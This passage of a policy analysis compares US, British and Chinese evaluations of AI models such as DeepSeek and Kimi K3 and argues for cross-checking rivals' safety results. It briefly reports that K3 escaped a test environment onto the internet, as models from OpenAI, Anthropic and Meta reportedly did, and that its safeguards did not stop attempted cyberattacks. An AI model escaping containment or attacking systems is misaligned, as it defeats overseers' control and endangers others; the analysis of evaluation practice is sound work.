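The agency's own summary also overstates its results in places. NIST states that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but its figure covers only one American model, which cost 35% less than V3.1 to reach a similar level on 13 benchmarks. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, seems to contradict this. According to a Chinese translation, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), it found that Chinese models' prices were up to 17 times lower. Both can be right, because a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per task. A model that charges half as much per token but produces three times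 as many tokens costs 50% more per task.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is worded more carefully and doesn't quote Lutnick or any other official. UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary and describe K3 as "significantly below" the leading models at hacking, which their scores support. They also report that four closed models had completed the simulated network attack before K3 did.

In his letter, Khanna correctly quotes this assessment's finding that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and treats this as a risk posed by Chinese models. But the assessment didn't compare K3's safeguards with American ones. Khanna also mentions that K3 escaped from a test environment onto the internet. The Center for AI Safety reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had done the same.

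No Chinese ministry appears to have responded to CAISI with test results. The closest equivalent is an article published in September 2026 by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Chen named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that makes it easier to find security flaws and turn them into weapons. Like Lutnick, he warned about the other country's models. The news report mentions no measurements behind his claim, but the American and British tests support it, since the best hacking models in those tests were American.

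Chinese state media publish figures on the capability gap, but the ones China Daily used in October came from Bloomberg Intelligence and Stanford, so they don't count as Chinese confirmation of American measurements.

### When rivals agree

Concordia AI in Beijing and CAISI both found that leading American models had stronger safeguards than the Chinese models they tested. Their agreement is stronger evidence than two matching results from the same country would be, because the two organisations have different reasons to be biased.

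A calculation with invented numbers shows why a report is stronger evidence when its source has no reason to favour the result. Suppose there is initially a 50% probability that American safeguards are stronger. Suppose also that CAISI would report this 90% of the time if it is true and, because of political pressure, 45% of the time if it is false. Its report would double the odds and raise the probability to 67%. Now suppose Concordia has no reason to favour American companies, and would report the same thing 90% of the time if it is true but only 15% of the time if it is false. Its report alone would raise the probability from 50% to 86%, and the two reports together would raise it to 92%.

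The 92% figure depends on the two testers making their mistakes independently, and they may not. Both used Cybench to measure hacking skills, and each attacked models with about 30 jailbreaks, some of which may be the same. The American services they tested also include filters. If Concordia, like CAISI, ran the Chinese models without filters, both may have measured the effect of filters more than the effect of training.

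Concordia is also a private organisation, so its finding is not an admission by the Chinese government. Its work with Z.ai and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab would, if anything, give it a reason to be lenient towards Chinese models. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which has closer ties to the state, also ranked Claude models first, but it placed DeepSeek about level with GPT. The evidence from China therefore supports CAISI's finding more clearly for Claude than for American models in general.

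### Tests that allies run together

UK AISI and CAISI produced the Kimi K3 results together, so those results count as one measurement. UK AISI's separate study of GLM-5.2, which used largely different tasks, is better support for CAISI's results.

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan, founded the international network of AI institutes in 2024. The network has organised joint testing exercises, and in the first, several institutes tested Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 405B. Such exercises can reveal whether institutes get different scores because they use different settings. They are less useful for finding faults in the test itself, because a badly written question distorts the scores of every institute that uses it. China was not a founding member, so agreement within the network is agreement among countries that mostly cooperate already.

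Chinese and Western testers do meet elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists contributors from CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia alongside staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, but none from CAISI. The contributors took part as individuals and agreed on which research matters most, including secure ways to run evaluations and tests that still work when a model recognises them, but the work involved no shared measurements.

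### What the US–China talks have said about testing

Evaluation has played little part in the official talks. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Trump's remarks suggested that they had discussed little about AI beyond cooperating on shared safety standards, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the planned talks were meant to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, as Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports.

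In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They are almost identical, except that the American government calls the technology "Super Intelligence", and neither quoted passage mentions testing. On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue. Neither government appears to have published anything from it about evaluation.

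Concordia AI quotes two Chinese experts, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who proposes technical exchanges on safety evaluation, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who suggests that China and the US share their evaluation methods. Cai adds that China would not accept assessment frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Sharing methods would help even if neither country accepted the other's scores. Each could run the other's tests on downloadable models and tell whether a disagreement was real or came from different test settings.

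Such exchanges need the right participants. At the previous talks, in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted U.S. export controls lifted. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" if the governments lack agencies that can evaluate models and act on the results. An American testing agency without a permanent director makes that outcome more likely.

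### Results within 72 hours

*Red Lines* proposes that the US Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release. The assessment would cover weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking. A fixed deadline would make it harder for officials to hold back results for months, as they reportedly did with CAISI's first tests of DeepSeek R1.

Three days is very little time, however, given that the Kimi K3 assessment took a week and covered only a few hacking tests. A rushed test could also underestimate a model if hosting companies haven't yet learned to run it properly. A 72-hour assessment would work best as a first warning, followed by fuller results. UK AISI and CAISI updated their K3 page in August, about three weeks after publishing it.

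### Whether to use a rival's results

People who want to discount a rival state's results usually start with its motives. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. If that is right, Chinese officials might present flattering safety results to win concessions on chip exports. The Chinese magazine that translated *Red Lines* was similarly distrustful, telling its readers that the report does not represent objective fact and that its talk of threats ultimately serves to lobby for action against China.

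Ignoring every result from a rival would throw away useful information. On July 22, 2026, Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. A day later, the joint assessment showed K3 far behind the best American models at hacking. Chinese readers had good reason to suspect an American result of this kind, but they could check K3's score as soon as Moonshot released the weights.

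A result is also more credible if it embarrasses the government that published it. China's CAICT reported that Chinese coding models often helped with attacks, and the US agency CAISI cut its estimate of China's lag from eight months to six. This rule has exceptions, because a security agency seeking a bigger budget can gain by exaggerating a rival's progress.

Warnings are worth checking whoever issues them. As the Carnegie Endowment points out, people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether a company built it in San Francisco or Shenzhen. If a Chinese institute reported a new way around Claude's safeguards, Anthropic could try it the same day and would lose very little if the report were wrong.

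For downloadable models, a government can check a rival's results by re-running a random sample of the tests. Suppose the United States publishes 20 scores for Chinese open-weight models and four are badly wrong. If Chinese testers re-run five of the tests, they have a 72% chance of including at least one bad score, and if they re-run ten, the chance is 96%. This check would not cover tests that the Americans ran but never published.
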